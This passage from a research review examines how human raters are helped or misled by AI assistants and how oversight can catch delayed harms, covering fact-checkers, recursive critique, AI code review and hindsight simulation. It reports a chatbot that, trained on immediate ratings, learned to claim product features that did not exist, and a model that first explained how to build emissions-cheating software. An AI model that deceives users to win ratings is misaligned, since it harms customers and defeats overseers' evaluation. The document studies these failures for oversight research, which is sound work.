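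A helper that ran more demanding tests would make this kind of exploitation harder, but its value would still depend on whether raters noticed its mistakes.

### When raters trust the help too much

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. It was right about 88 percent of the time, while individual raters were right 75 percent of the time. But people were more accurate on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. The researchers used these sentences to test nine forms of help, each showing raters a different part of the fact-checker's work.

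Raters working alone judged 69.3 percent of the 280 sentences correctly. Those who saw only search results and quoted evidence reached 73.3 percent, the only statistically significant improvement from any form of help. This evidence raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86 percent when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing raters arguments for two opposing verdicts avoided this over-reliance but did not make them more accurate than unaided raters.

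Jain and colleagues got their best result by keeping the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and giving the remaining sentences to several raters who saw the evidence. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone.

As raters gained experience, evidence stopped helping them on the difficult sentences. In a later round, showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence level, made them less accurate. By then, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75 to 83 percent.

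*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly unsafe plans by AI agents and possible deception by AI models. With one form of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. With the other, an AI divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

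Overall accuracy was similar without help (62.5 percent), with the candidate answers (61.7 percent) and with the smaller questions (64.5 percent). But on items the AI got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the candidate answers and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the smaller questions. Gains on items the AI got right offset these losses in the average. Raters also became worse at recognizing one group of unsafe plans, which they judged correctly 89.7 percent of the time alone and 81.2 or 84.9 percent of the time with help, depending on the type of help.

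Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not have caused the whole decline. Their helpers also proposed answers, whereas a critic raises objections to someone else's answer. A rater can check an objection on its own merits, and the contractors who used CriticGPT often rejected its comments. The new results give reason for caution about AI help that supplies conclusions, but they do not overturn the earlier findings on critiques.

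Reading the same AI critique may make raters' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small study in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have resolved real uncertainties, or it may have led all four people to overlook the same things. Research papers have no answer key that would show which happened.

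One way to measure over-reliance on AI help is to plant errors in it and see whether people notice them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve experts from universities in Taiwan rated teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the scores by at least two points, and had told the experts only that the assistant could be wrong. But one standard of comparison was the average of the experts' own unaided ratings, which reflects expert opinion rather than how much pupils learned from the lesson.

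### Critiques of critiques

Recursive reward modeling would also use helpers to evaluate other helpers. McAleese and colleagues regard critique as only the first step of that plan and did not know whether further steps would work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested several steps with exam questions, at first with people in every role. Some of their 32 participants answered the questions. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants compared two critiques in the same way, and at a third level, participants compared two of those comparisons.

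Each level draws on the work of more people, so it would probably be more accurate even if critiques were useless. The researchers therefore also let people vote at each level, with enough voters to make the total effort equal. On high school math questions, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Level | One person | Vote with equal total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3 | 85.9 |
| Critique of answers | 82.5 | 88.3 |
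| Critique of critiques | 90.6 | 91.2 |
| Third-level critique | 93.8 | 93.8 |

The first column rises by more than 27 points, but a simple vote among answers accounts for about 20 of those points. The last step adds less than 3 points to the vote's accuracy, or fewer than two questions on a 64-question test. Critiques of critiques therefore helped in this experiment, but much less than the accuracy of individual participants suggests.

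The gains stopped sooner when people judged work by AI models. On math questions that were too hard for most participants, people working alone got 44 percent right. They got 69 percent right when they compared answers from an AI model and 70 percent when they also compared its critiques, but only 66 percent with another level of critiques. The model alone got 63 percent right, so the combination beat both the people and the model. Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that AI models did poorly when they judged the higher-level critiques themselves. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

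### What could replace the planted bug

In the experiments where AI help improved the ratings, someone could determine at the time of the rating whether the work was flawed. Raters could compare a summary with its source or run a program. The researchers had descriptions of the planted flaws, expert labels for the Gemini sentences and answer keys for the exams. CriticGPT's training also relied on known flaws, because contractors who knew the bug could tell which critiques had found it.

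A contractor cannot insert a delayed harm in this way. They could edit a tutor's replies so that the tutor does more of the pupil's thinking, but they could only suspect that pupils would learn less as a result. Rewarding critiques that point out such edits would teach the critic what contractors believe about teaching, which is useful only to the extent that those beliefs are right.

Dividing a question into smaller ones may not make the answer easier to evaluate. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an AI system that answers a question about how to solve climate change. Evaluating the answer may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change. The helper's task would then be no easier to evaluate than the original one.

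The closest equivalent to a planted bug would be a past case with a known outcome. Developers could take the replies an earlier tutor gave in September and the results of a trial comparing its pupils with similar pupils who did not use it. The critic would see only the replies and the information available in September. Raters would see the trial results and prefer critiques that had predicted the actual harm and explained it correctly. Their ratings would be hindsight feedback, meaning feedback from people who have seen the outcome. The set of past cases would also need to include tutors that did no harm, so that the critic did not learn to condemn every tutor.

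These cases would be expensive. Suppose a tutor lowers exam marks by 3 points on average, and the standard deviation of pupils' marks is 15 points. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs this many pupils in each group:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (3/15)² = 392

One case would therefore take nearly 800 pupils and a school year, or more pupils if the trial assigned whole classes to the tutor. By comparison, Saunders and colleagues released tens of thousands of critiques and related training examples written by people. The trial would produce many replies but only one outcome for all of them, so researchers could not tell from it which replies had done the harm.

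Old cases have other weaknesses as a substitute. If the critic's training data included news of a tutor's failure, the critic could recall the outcome instead of predicting it. It might also learn the faults of earlier tutors and miss new faults. Simulated outcomes would be quicker to produce, but a critic trained on them would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

A critic might not need training on delayed harms if its skills carry over from other tasks, and there is some evidence that they do. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these reviews, the person found that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without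 critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

The 24 percent covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so some of the difference may arise because the critic picked out weaker answers, and some because its comments helped the reviewers. Both effects would be useful, and together they are good evidence that a critic trained on bugs can find flaws in other kinds of work. But the reviewers could check each comment against the answer, and in about three-quarters of cases they did not lower the rating substantially. A rater who is warned about a harm that would appear only after deployment cannot discard false alarms in the same way.

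A critic that has learned to check how a program handles unusual inputs might still help predict delayed harms, such as those that arise when a pupil uses an AI tutor every evening. Developers could test this by giving the critic past cases without their outcomes and comparing its predictions with those of experienced teachers. The test would need far fewer cases than training would. If the critic identified the harmful tutors more often than the teachers did, raters would have a reason to take its warnings about a new tutor seriously before exam results arrived.

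## Software faults that surface years later

Code offers the clearest cases of late harm that can be identified without a forecast. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a path check that accepts any folder whose name begins with the permitted folder's name. This fault is dormant until such a folder exists. Suppose the permitted folder is called "safedir", and four years later an administrator creates "safedir-payroll" beside it. The program will now open the payroll files for anyone who requests them, although nobody has changed the program.

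A reviewer in the first year can expose the fault by creating such a folder on a test machine and watching the program open a file it should refuse. The reviewer does not have to predict that someone will later create one. If AI help can reduce any delayed harm, it should reduce this kind, because the condition that triggers it can be reproduced during the review.

### Old faults in widely used code

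In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at computer security, and at first gave only selected organizations access to it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search popular programs for security vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible faults and ran the program to test for them. The staff had each run focus on a different file so that the runs would not all find the same fault, and used a final run to check whether each reported fault was real and important.

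The oldest fault found had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in code that tracks which parts of a network transmission have arrived. The code checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start. Ordinary traffic never exposed the omission, but an attacker could have used it to crash machines remotely.

Another fault was in the video software FFmpeg, which divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and reserves the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Nothing prevented a real slice from getting that number, but real videos use only a handful of slices per frame. Programmers made this mistake in 2003. According to Carlini and colleagues, it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a reorganization of the code changed its effects. It was not among the most serious faults, but human reviewers and automated tests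 then missed it for sixteen years.

A careful reviewer in 2003 could have noticed that the numbers might clash, but could not have known that a change seven years later would make the clash dangerous. By 2010 all the evidence was in the code. Developers can catch faults like this by reviewing the whole program again when part of it changes, and AI makes such reviews much cheaper. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They found the 27-year-old fault and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the fault cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

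### How often the reports are right

Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory. They chose these partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects such errors while the program runs, which separates real faults from invented ones. Anthropic sent the developers of the Firefox browser reports of 112 faults that an earlier model had found, and all 112 proved real.

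AI vulnerability reports can be much less accurate when no crash test can confirm them. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, describes a Mythos scan of the data-transfer program, which has more than twenty billion installations. The scan listed five vulnerabilities that the model had "confirmed" by rereading the code, none of them a memory error. Stenberg's team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Five findings are too few to establish an error rate, and the scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms. But whether a documented shortcoming counts as a vulnerability depends on what the developers promised their users, so a crash test cannot determine it.

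Larger counts are more favorable. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real, so about 6 percent were false reports. The share of false reports may be higher among the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also states that the 94.2 percent includes duplicates and real faults that a project's maintainers do not plan to fix.

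Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, doubted an earlier version of this figure in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noting that Anthropic's published list contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than repaired ones. That is a reason to examine the list closely, but it does not give a rate of false reports, because Anthropic also withdraws entries for real faults that someone else had already reported.

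None of these figures shows how many faults the models missed, because nobody knows how many remain in real programs. Competition organizers can count misses if they plant the faults themselves. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, automated systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to search real programs containing 63 known vulnerabilities. The organizers had written most of these, basing them on past faults, so that an AI system could not succeed by remembering a published case. A system earned points for an input that made the program misbehave, and more for a working repair. Inaccurate submissions reduced its score, but a system lost only 6 percent if half its submissions were wrong.

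Planted faults can measure misses only for the kinds of fault that the organizers thought to plant. AI tools found more new instances of familiar kinds of vulnerability in curl than any earlier tools had, but Stenberg had not seen them report a new kind.

### Judging the damage

How much harm a software fault will do depends on who uses the program, whether outsiders can reach the faulty part, and what they could do there, so confirming that the fault exists is not enough to predict the harm. Security specialists summarize their judgments of these factors in a severity rating, which is closer to a forecast than detecting the fault is.

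Early results suggested that Claude could rate severity well. Carlini and colleagues had experts check 198 reports, and the experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89 percent of cases. But in a larger check, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6 percent as real faults but only 62.4 percent as high or critical. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers may play down faults in their own work, but they also know how people use it. Both comparisons suggest that the model finds faults more reliably than it judges their consequences.

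Finding a fault prevents harm only if someone then repairs it. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that almost none of the reported vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic said that early publication would help attackers and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported.

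### AI review before release

Catching a fault before release avoids having to deal with it years later. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses on every change to its own code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Most earlier attempts at AI review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some nearby code. This reviewer can read the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

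Developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so OpenAI accepted some missed faults in return for more accurate comments. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P is a probability and each C is a cost. As an illustration, suppose a comment has a 10 percent chance of being right and would save an hour if it were. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10 minutes in distraction and lost trust. The value is 0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should stay silent. But if the fault would cost 100 hours of work four years later, the same comment is worth nearly ten hours. A reviewer tuned to what developers find useful this week may therefore leave out warnings about rare but expensive faults.

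OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments. Many comments were therefore useful at the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many later failures they prevented. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes afterwards, but they give no figure. They also use automated checks when training models to write code, where they aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Training can therefore discourage dormant faults directly, provided the checks detect them.

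### Whether a revert rate captures late damage

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes only part of this increase to AI, about a factor of 1.5 by its main estimate.

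The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written review comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review declined as signs of automation increased.

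Even so, the company accepted nearly the same share of proposed changes as before, and a slightly smaller share of changes were reverts, which undo an earlier change. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 14 days. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such short-term measures miss defects, incidents and how easily developers can change the code later.

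A revert rate is good at detecting changes that break something immediately, but poor at detecting dormant faults. Suppose dormant faults surface at random times, after five years on average. Fewer than 1 percent would surface within 14 days. If AI doubled the share of changes with a dormant fault from 5 to 10 percent, the share of changes fixed within 14 days would rise by about 0.04 percentage points. He et al. could not distinguish differences of 0.3 and 0.6 points from chance, so they could not have detected an effect this small.

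Growth in output can also hide a rise in reverts. If a company reverts 10 of 1,000 changes one month and 15 of 2,000 a few months later, its revert rate falls from 1 to 0.75 percent even though it has undone more changes. A study by He and colleagues similarly estimated that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with AI use, while all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. And when a fault surfaces after several years, other code usually depends on the faulty part, so developers are more likely to write a fix than to undo the original change.

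The company could learn more by recording, for every serious failure, when the faulty code was written, who or what wrote it, and which reviewers approved it. After several years, it could compare failures in AI-written and human-written code of the same age. The comparison would be observational and could be biased, since developers may give AI the safer tasks, but it would count actual failures.

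### Code that works but is hard to change

Correct code can still cause trouble later. Suppose a school's grading program uses a pass mark of 50, and an AI assistant writes the number 50 in thirty places instead of storing it once. The program works correctly, but if the school later raises the pass mark to 55, a developer must find all thirty places and avoid changing any 50 that means something else.

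A critic can point out the repetition in the code, but how much it matters depends on how often the pass mark changes. If the tidier version takes an extra hour to write and saves three hours each time the mark changes, it is worth writing if the school is likely to change the mark at least once, and a waste of time if it never does. No test on the day of the review can show whether the school will change it.

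Researchers often look for early signs of such faults. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared AI-written and human-written changes meant to make programs faster. About 40 percent of the AI's changes and 42 percent of the human ones increased the average complexity of the code, but the largest increases came from AI. Projects accepted the AI's changes after a median of less than two minutes, compared with more than two and a half hours for the human ones, so reviewers had little time to consider the long-term effects of the AI's changes. The comparison treats each change separately, so it would miss small increases in complexity that add up over hundreds of changes.

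Evidence on the later effects of AI-generated code is mixed. In research reviewed by He and colleagues, Liu and co-authors found that such code introduces technical debt, shortcuts that make later work harder. Popescu and co-authors found that developers rewrite agent-written code more often. But in a controlled experiment, Borg and co-authors had developers extend code that other people had written with AI help, and found no evidence that this help made the later work harder. The experiment comes closest to measuring the harm itself, because the later developers had to work with the code. The other two findings may partly reflect which tasks people give to AI.

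In He and colleagues' data, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The older repositories also use older technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference. If age is the cause, the gains in today's new code could shrink as that code ages, and a 28-month study would barely begin to show the decline.

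Developers can find some of these faults early by testing how easily a program can be changed. They could list ten changes that a customer could plausibly request, have AI agents make them to two versions of the program, and compare how long the changes take and how many new bugs they introduce. This would expose the thirty copies of the pass mark if the list included a new pass mark. How well the test predicts later problems would depend on how closely the list matches later requests, and on whether code that is easy for AI agents to change is also easy for people to change.

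### From code to other outputs

AI helpers should be able to find dormant faults in many things besides code. They could search a tutor's lessons for rules that fail in next year's topics, or a contract for clauses that conflict when a payment is late. In both cases, the helper can name the condition that triggers the fault, and the rater can work through it immediately. These checks would be less dependable than running a program. The curl scan suggests that raters should expect more false alarms where they must rely on reading and on what someone intended.

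The tutor that does too much of the pupils' thinking has no hidden condition that a rater could test. A helper can point to the complete solutions, as a critic can point to the repeated pass mark, but the rater still needs an estimate of their consequences. In software, Claude agreed least with people who knew the projects when it judged the consequences of faults. When it was wrong, it usually rated the fault as too serious, and a helper with the same tendency would warn about many harmless replies.

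Repeated review may be easier to transfer. The FFmpeg mistake became dangerous only after a later change. Similarly, a complete solution from the tutor may do little harm while a teacher supervises pupils, but much more once the school moves the tutor to homework. A helper that reviewed the tutor's replies again after such a change would have information that the raters could not have had during training. The company might then correct the tutor in November instead of June, although pupils would have been using it for weeks by then.

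## Training on simulated consequences

A company that can't wait for June's exam results could have another AI model simulate what might follow from a tutor's reply. The rater would see the simulated result before giving hindsight feedback, so the rating could be no better than the simulation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

An AI's answer can change what the rater expects to happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training can therefore raise ratings by making people too optimistic. Their remedy is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

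Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a store's chatbot about three sets. The chatbot has the product data and the shopper does not. Let s stand for the facts that decide how a purchase turns out, and U(s) for the value the shopper gets if those facts hold. Liang and colleagues define this value as the sum of the rewards the shopper receives after the conversation, with later rewards counting less. The foresight value is

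V_foresight = Σₛ b(s) · U(s)

where b(s) is the probability the shopper gives to s after hearing the advice. The hindsight value is

V_hindsight = Σₛ p(s) · U(s)

where p(s) is the simulator's probability for s.

Suppose a TV is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it does not. The chatbot claims that the cheapest TV has 8K, and the shopper becomes 95 percent sure of it. The foresight value of buying that TV is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the shopper gives the chatbot a high rating. If the simulated probability that the TV has 8K is only 10 percent, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A false claim raises the foresight value but does not change the hindsight value, provided the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

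In training, the chatbot gives its advice, and the shopper decides which set to buy, if any. The simulator then produces the outcome, such as whether the set has the required feature. The rater judges the advice only after this. With "partial hindsight", the rater sees limited information about the outcome, as a real customer would, while with "oracle hindsight" the rater sees all of it.

Simulated users alone do not provide hindsight. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes training a small assistant in conversations with simulated users, whose ratings of each turn were one source of reward. Those ratings measure satisfaction during the conversation, before the advice has had any consequences.

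### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues used AI models for every role during training. Two small Llama models gave advice about products, restaurants and online courses. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and compared the advice. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

To check these AI raters, the researchers asked 30 people to compare two stores' chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the AI rater in all ten. This is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of about 75 percent could also produce ten matches out of ten.

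The researchers used a score they call true utility to measure how well customers did. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys an item without the required feature scores −1. For an item with the feature, the score is the lowest price of any such item divided by the price paid. If a customer requires 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

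After one of the small models was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers mostly gave it the top rating, but their average utility was −0.71, so many had bought something that did not meet their needs. The model had learned to claim features that products lacked or that the product data did not mention. Training with partial hindsight instead raised the average utility to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested trained models on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned a chatbot about the options and decided whether to buy. After rating the chatbot, buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Participants then gave a second rating, and buyers could keep or return the item. The averages were:

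| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's initial ratings of the two chatbots differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance, but one chatbot led them to much worse decisions. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss harm, and that training on simulated outcomes can teach a model to avoid it.

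The study provides less evidence about harm that takes months to appear, because participants typically finished in about five minutes and were not spending their own money. The bad outcomes came largely from false statements about products. The simulator's advantage in this experiment was access to facts that already existed, and an assisted evaluator with the product data could have caught the false statements before anyone bought anything.

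The training did affect performance on other tasks. A model trained only on shopping conversations averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. The model seems to have become somewhat more truthful in general, which should prevent some delayed harms. Greater truthfulness would do little to improve a tutor that writes out correct solutions, because it is already truthful.

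### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation can work even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's answer does not influence those mistakes. They tested this by using the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator. Average utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model and far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

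A weak simulator was therefore good enough for this task. But the simulated future was a single purchase, and the designers had the facts that determined whether it was good. The simulator did not have to predict how people's habits or institutions would change.

Keeping the conversation out of the simulator still leaves the chatbot one way to exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator overestimates how long one brand of television lasts, the chatbot cannot change that estimate, but it will earn better ratings when shoppers buy the brand, so training will teach it to recommend the brand. An error that raised the estimated value of every television equally would do no damage, because raters would still prefer the same advice.

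The same thing could happen with the tutor. Suppose hints raise pupils' June marks by 2 points and complete solutions lower them by 3. A simulator built on data from before AI tutors might predict a gain of 2 points from hints and 4 from complete solutions, because pupils who finished their homework used to do well in exams. A rater who trusts these predictions will choose the complete solutions, and collecting more ratings will not correct the mistake.

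Separating the simulator from the AI's answer is also harder in teaching. A chatbot's sales pitch affects the shopper's later welfare mainly through what the shopper buys, so the simulator can predict that welfare from the purchase alone. With an AI tutor, the outcome of interest is how the explanation changes the pupil's understanding, so the simulator needs the explanation or a record of what the pupil did with it. The tutor could then learn to write explanations whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

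Simulated students have so far been unreliable in how they respond to feedback. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested AI models that play students with a particular misconception. The models received feedback on that misconception, feedback on a different one, or generic feedback. In all the models tested, students changed their answers barely more often after feedback on the right misconception than after feedback on the wrong one. More capable models tended to solve the problem again instead of playing a student who still held the misconception.

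A company that trained its tutor on such simulated pupils would see them improve whether or not the tutor had correctly diagnosed their mistakes. Better simulators may fix this. The test suggests that before the company trusts simulated pupils to rank two tutors, it should check that the pupils learn more from relevant help than from irrelevant help.

Longer simulations also give the rater more to read. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026), which simulates students over many interactions, cites research in which AI judges and reward models became much less accurate as the records they judged grew longer. A rater might therefore misjudge a simulated school year even if the record clearly shows the harm. The company could instead show raters the result of a simulated exam, but then they wouldn't see how the pupil reached it.

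Liang and colleagues do prove that extending a simulation makes feedback more accurate under certain assumptions. If the simulation covers N steps after the advice, the error in comparing two AI systems is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ sets how much later rewards count and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Dividing this by the largest possible difference in total value leaves γ^(N+1). Suppose each step is a week and γ is 0.99, so that next week counts almost as much as this one. A simulation of 40 weeks leaves a possible error of 66 percent of the largest difference. Reducing it to 5 percent takes almost six years of simulated time. These are worst cases, and many harms would show some sign much sooner. But the formula covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that everything before that point is correct.

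Even an accurate simulation of one choice can fail to show that another would have been better. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred a low price. Two models had such racks, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher worked as promised, so using it did not reveal that a suitable model was available for $180 less. Likewise, a pupil may pass in June and never find out how much more another tutor would have taught them. Simulating both choices would reveal the difference if the simulator could predict the outcome of each.

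### Searching through chains of events

A shopper bears most of the consequences of a bad purchase, but advice to a school or government can affect people who never see it. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for such cases. Given a user's request and a draft answer, a language model lists events that could follow if someone acted on the answer. It then lists events that could follow from each of those, and continues level by level.

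Suppose a head teacher asks how to replace the school's homework club with an AI tutor. In one chain of events, the club might close, and pupils might work alone, rely on the tutor and do worse in exams. Some parents might then pay for private lessons. Another chain might begin with teachers having more time to prepare their classes. The model labels each event's likelihood and severity as low, medium or high, and estimates whether the event would happen within days, months or years.

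The search stops at a set depth or when all the new events are unlikely. The program ranks the events by likelihood and severity, and the model identifies groups that the most important events would affect, such as families who cannot afford private lessons. It then describes each group's likely concerns. The original model receives these descriptions with a summary of the events and revises its answer.

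No person rates anything in this procedure. Sun and colleagues also used 12,000 prompts to train models to prefer the revised answers, so that not every new question would need a search. This avoids considerable computation because the search grows quickly. If each event leads to four others, the fifth level alone contains 1,024 events.

The researchers wrote a test for indirect harm, meaning harm that is not immediately obvious from the request. Its 100 prompts cover subjects such as education, work and relationships, and none is openly harmful. The event search was more than 20 percent better at identifying indirectly harmful prompts than other methods, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers.

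### What the indirect-harm test measures

An AI model wrote the 100 prompts, and a person checked them. A language model then proposed long-term consequences of each prompt, and annotators judged whether its reasoning led to a plausible harm. They assigned the final label using the model's suggestions and their own knowledge.

Nobody followed the advice and measured what happened, so the labels record plausible harms. In a hypothetical prompt, a teacher wants to give public prizes for perfect attendance. An annotator could reasonably label it harmful because sick children might come to school and infect others. Only data could show whether enough children would do so to outweigh the benefit of better attendance.

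Sun and colleagues also created the labels with a process similar to the method they were testing. Both use a language model to imagine consequences, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what could go wrong. A higher score shows that the search helps a model find harms that people consider plausible once someone points them out. Assisted evaluators need that ability, but they also need to know which plausible harms are likely, because a thorough enough search can find a bad outcome for almost any advice.

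Further evidence came from three older safety tests, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, comparing answers to 100 prompts from each. When an "uncensored" Vicuna model wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini simulated the events, answers revised after the search won 95, 77 and 52 percent of comparisons with the best of several ordinary attempts. The highest figure came from a test that consisted mostly of direct requests for harmful material. Refusing those requires little foresight, so these wins are weak evidence about delayed harm. GPT-4o may also favor answers that discuss consequences because they look more careful, even if the consequences are unrealistic.

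The method still helped when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and simulated the events, but on two of the three tests it helped less than it had with Vicuna. On the hardest test, it won 52 percent of comparisons and lost 39 percent. Some of the larger gains with Vicuna may therefore have come from the second model's knowledge.

Sun and colleagues classified 71.6 percent of the errors they examined in the simulated chains as causal, meaning that one event did not properly follow from another. Another 16.2 percent were logical, and only 1.4 percent were factual. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how many chains were wrong. The percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 74 errors. They suggest that fact-checking, the kind of help that has worked best in experiments with raters, would leave most of the simulator's errors uncorrected.

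Causal errors also accumulate. If each event has a 90 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance that five such steps all happen as described is 59 percent. At 70 percent per step, it is 17 percent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not properly model uncertainty about which events lead to which. A rater who reads a coherent story about the next five years could easily give it too much weight.

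The researchers adapted the Volkswagen emissions scandal to test the simulator against history. In their prompt, which left out the year and the names, an engineering manager asks for software that detects an emissions test and temporarily changes the engine's performance to pass it. The model's first answer explained how to build the software. The simulation then predicted public outrage and investigations by the authorities, and the revised answer strongly advised against the plan.

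The scandal became public in 2015 and received heavy news coverage. A model trained on web text could recognize the scheme without the company's name, since few other stories involve software that detects emissions tests. If the simulator relied on that coverage, its output is weak evidence that it could have predicted the scandal beforehand. The plan was also plainly deceptive, so a careful reviewer would have objected without any forecast. A fairer test would use decisions whose results became known after the model's training ended, including some that turned out well.

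The example is still useful because the model apparently had the knowledge to object but didn't use it in its first answer, before the simulation spelled out the consequences. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes a related weakness, which it calls consequence-blindness. Models trained for safety relied too much on surface features of a request and reasoned too little about what would happen. Training them on examples of reasoning about consequences made them better at resisting manipulation without making them less useful. Even when simulation adds no new knowledge, it can help by bringing relevant knowledge to the rater's or the model's attention.

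An AI helper may also use a simulator badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, overanalyzed and misinterpreted its results. Developers would therefore have to test the helper and the simulator together.

### Rewarding steps before their outcomes

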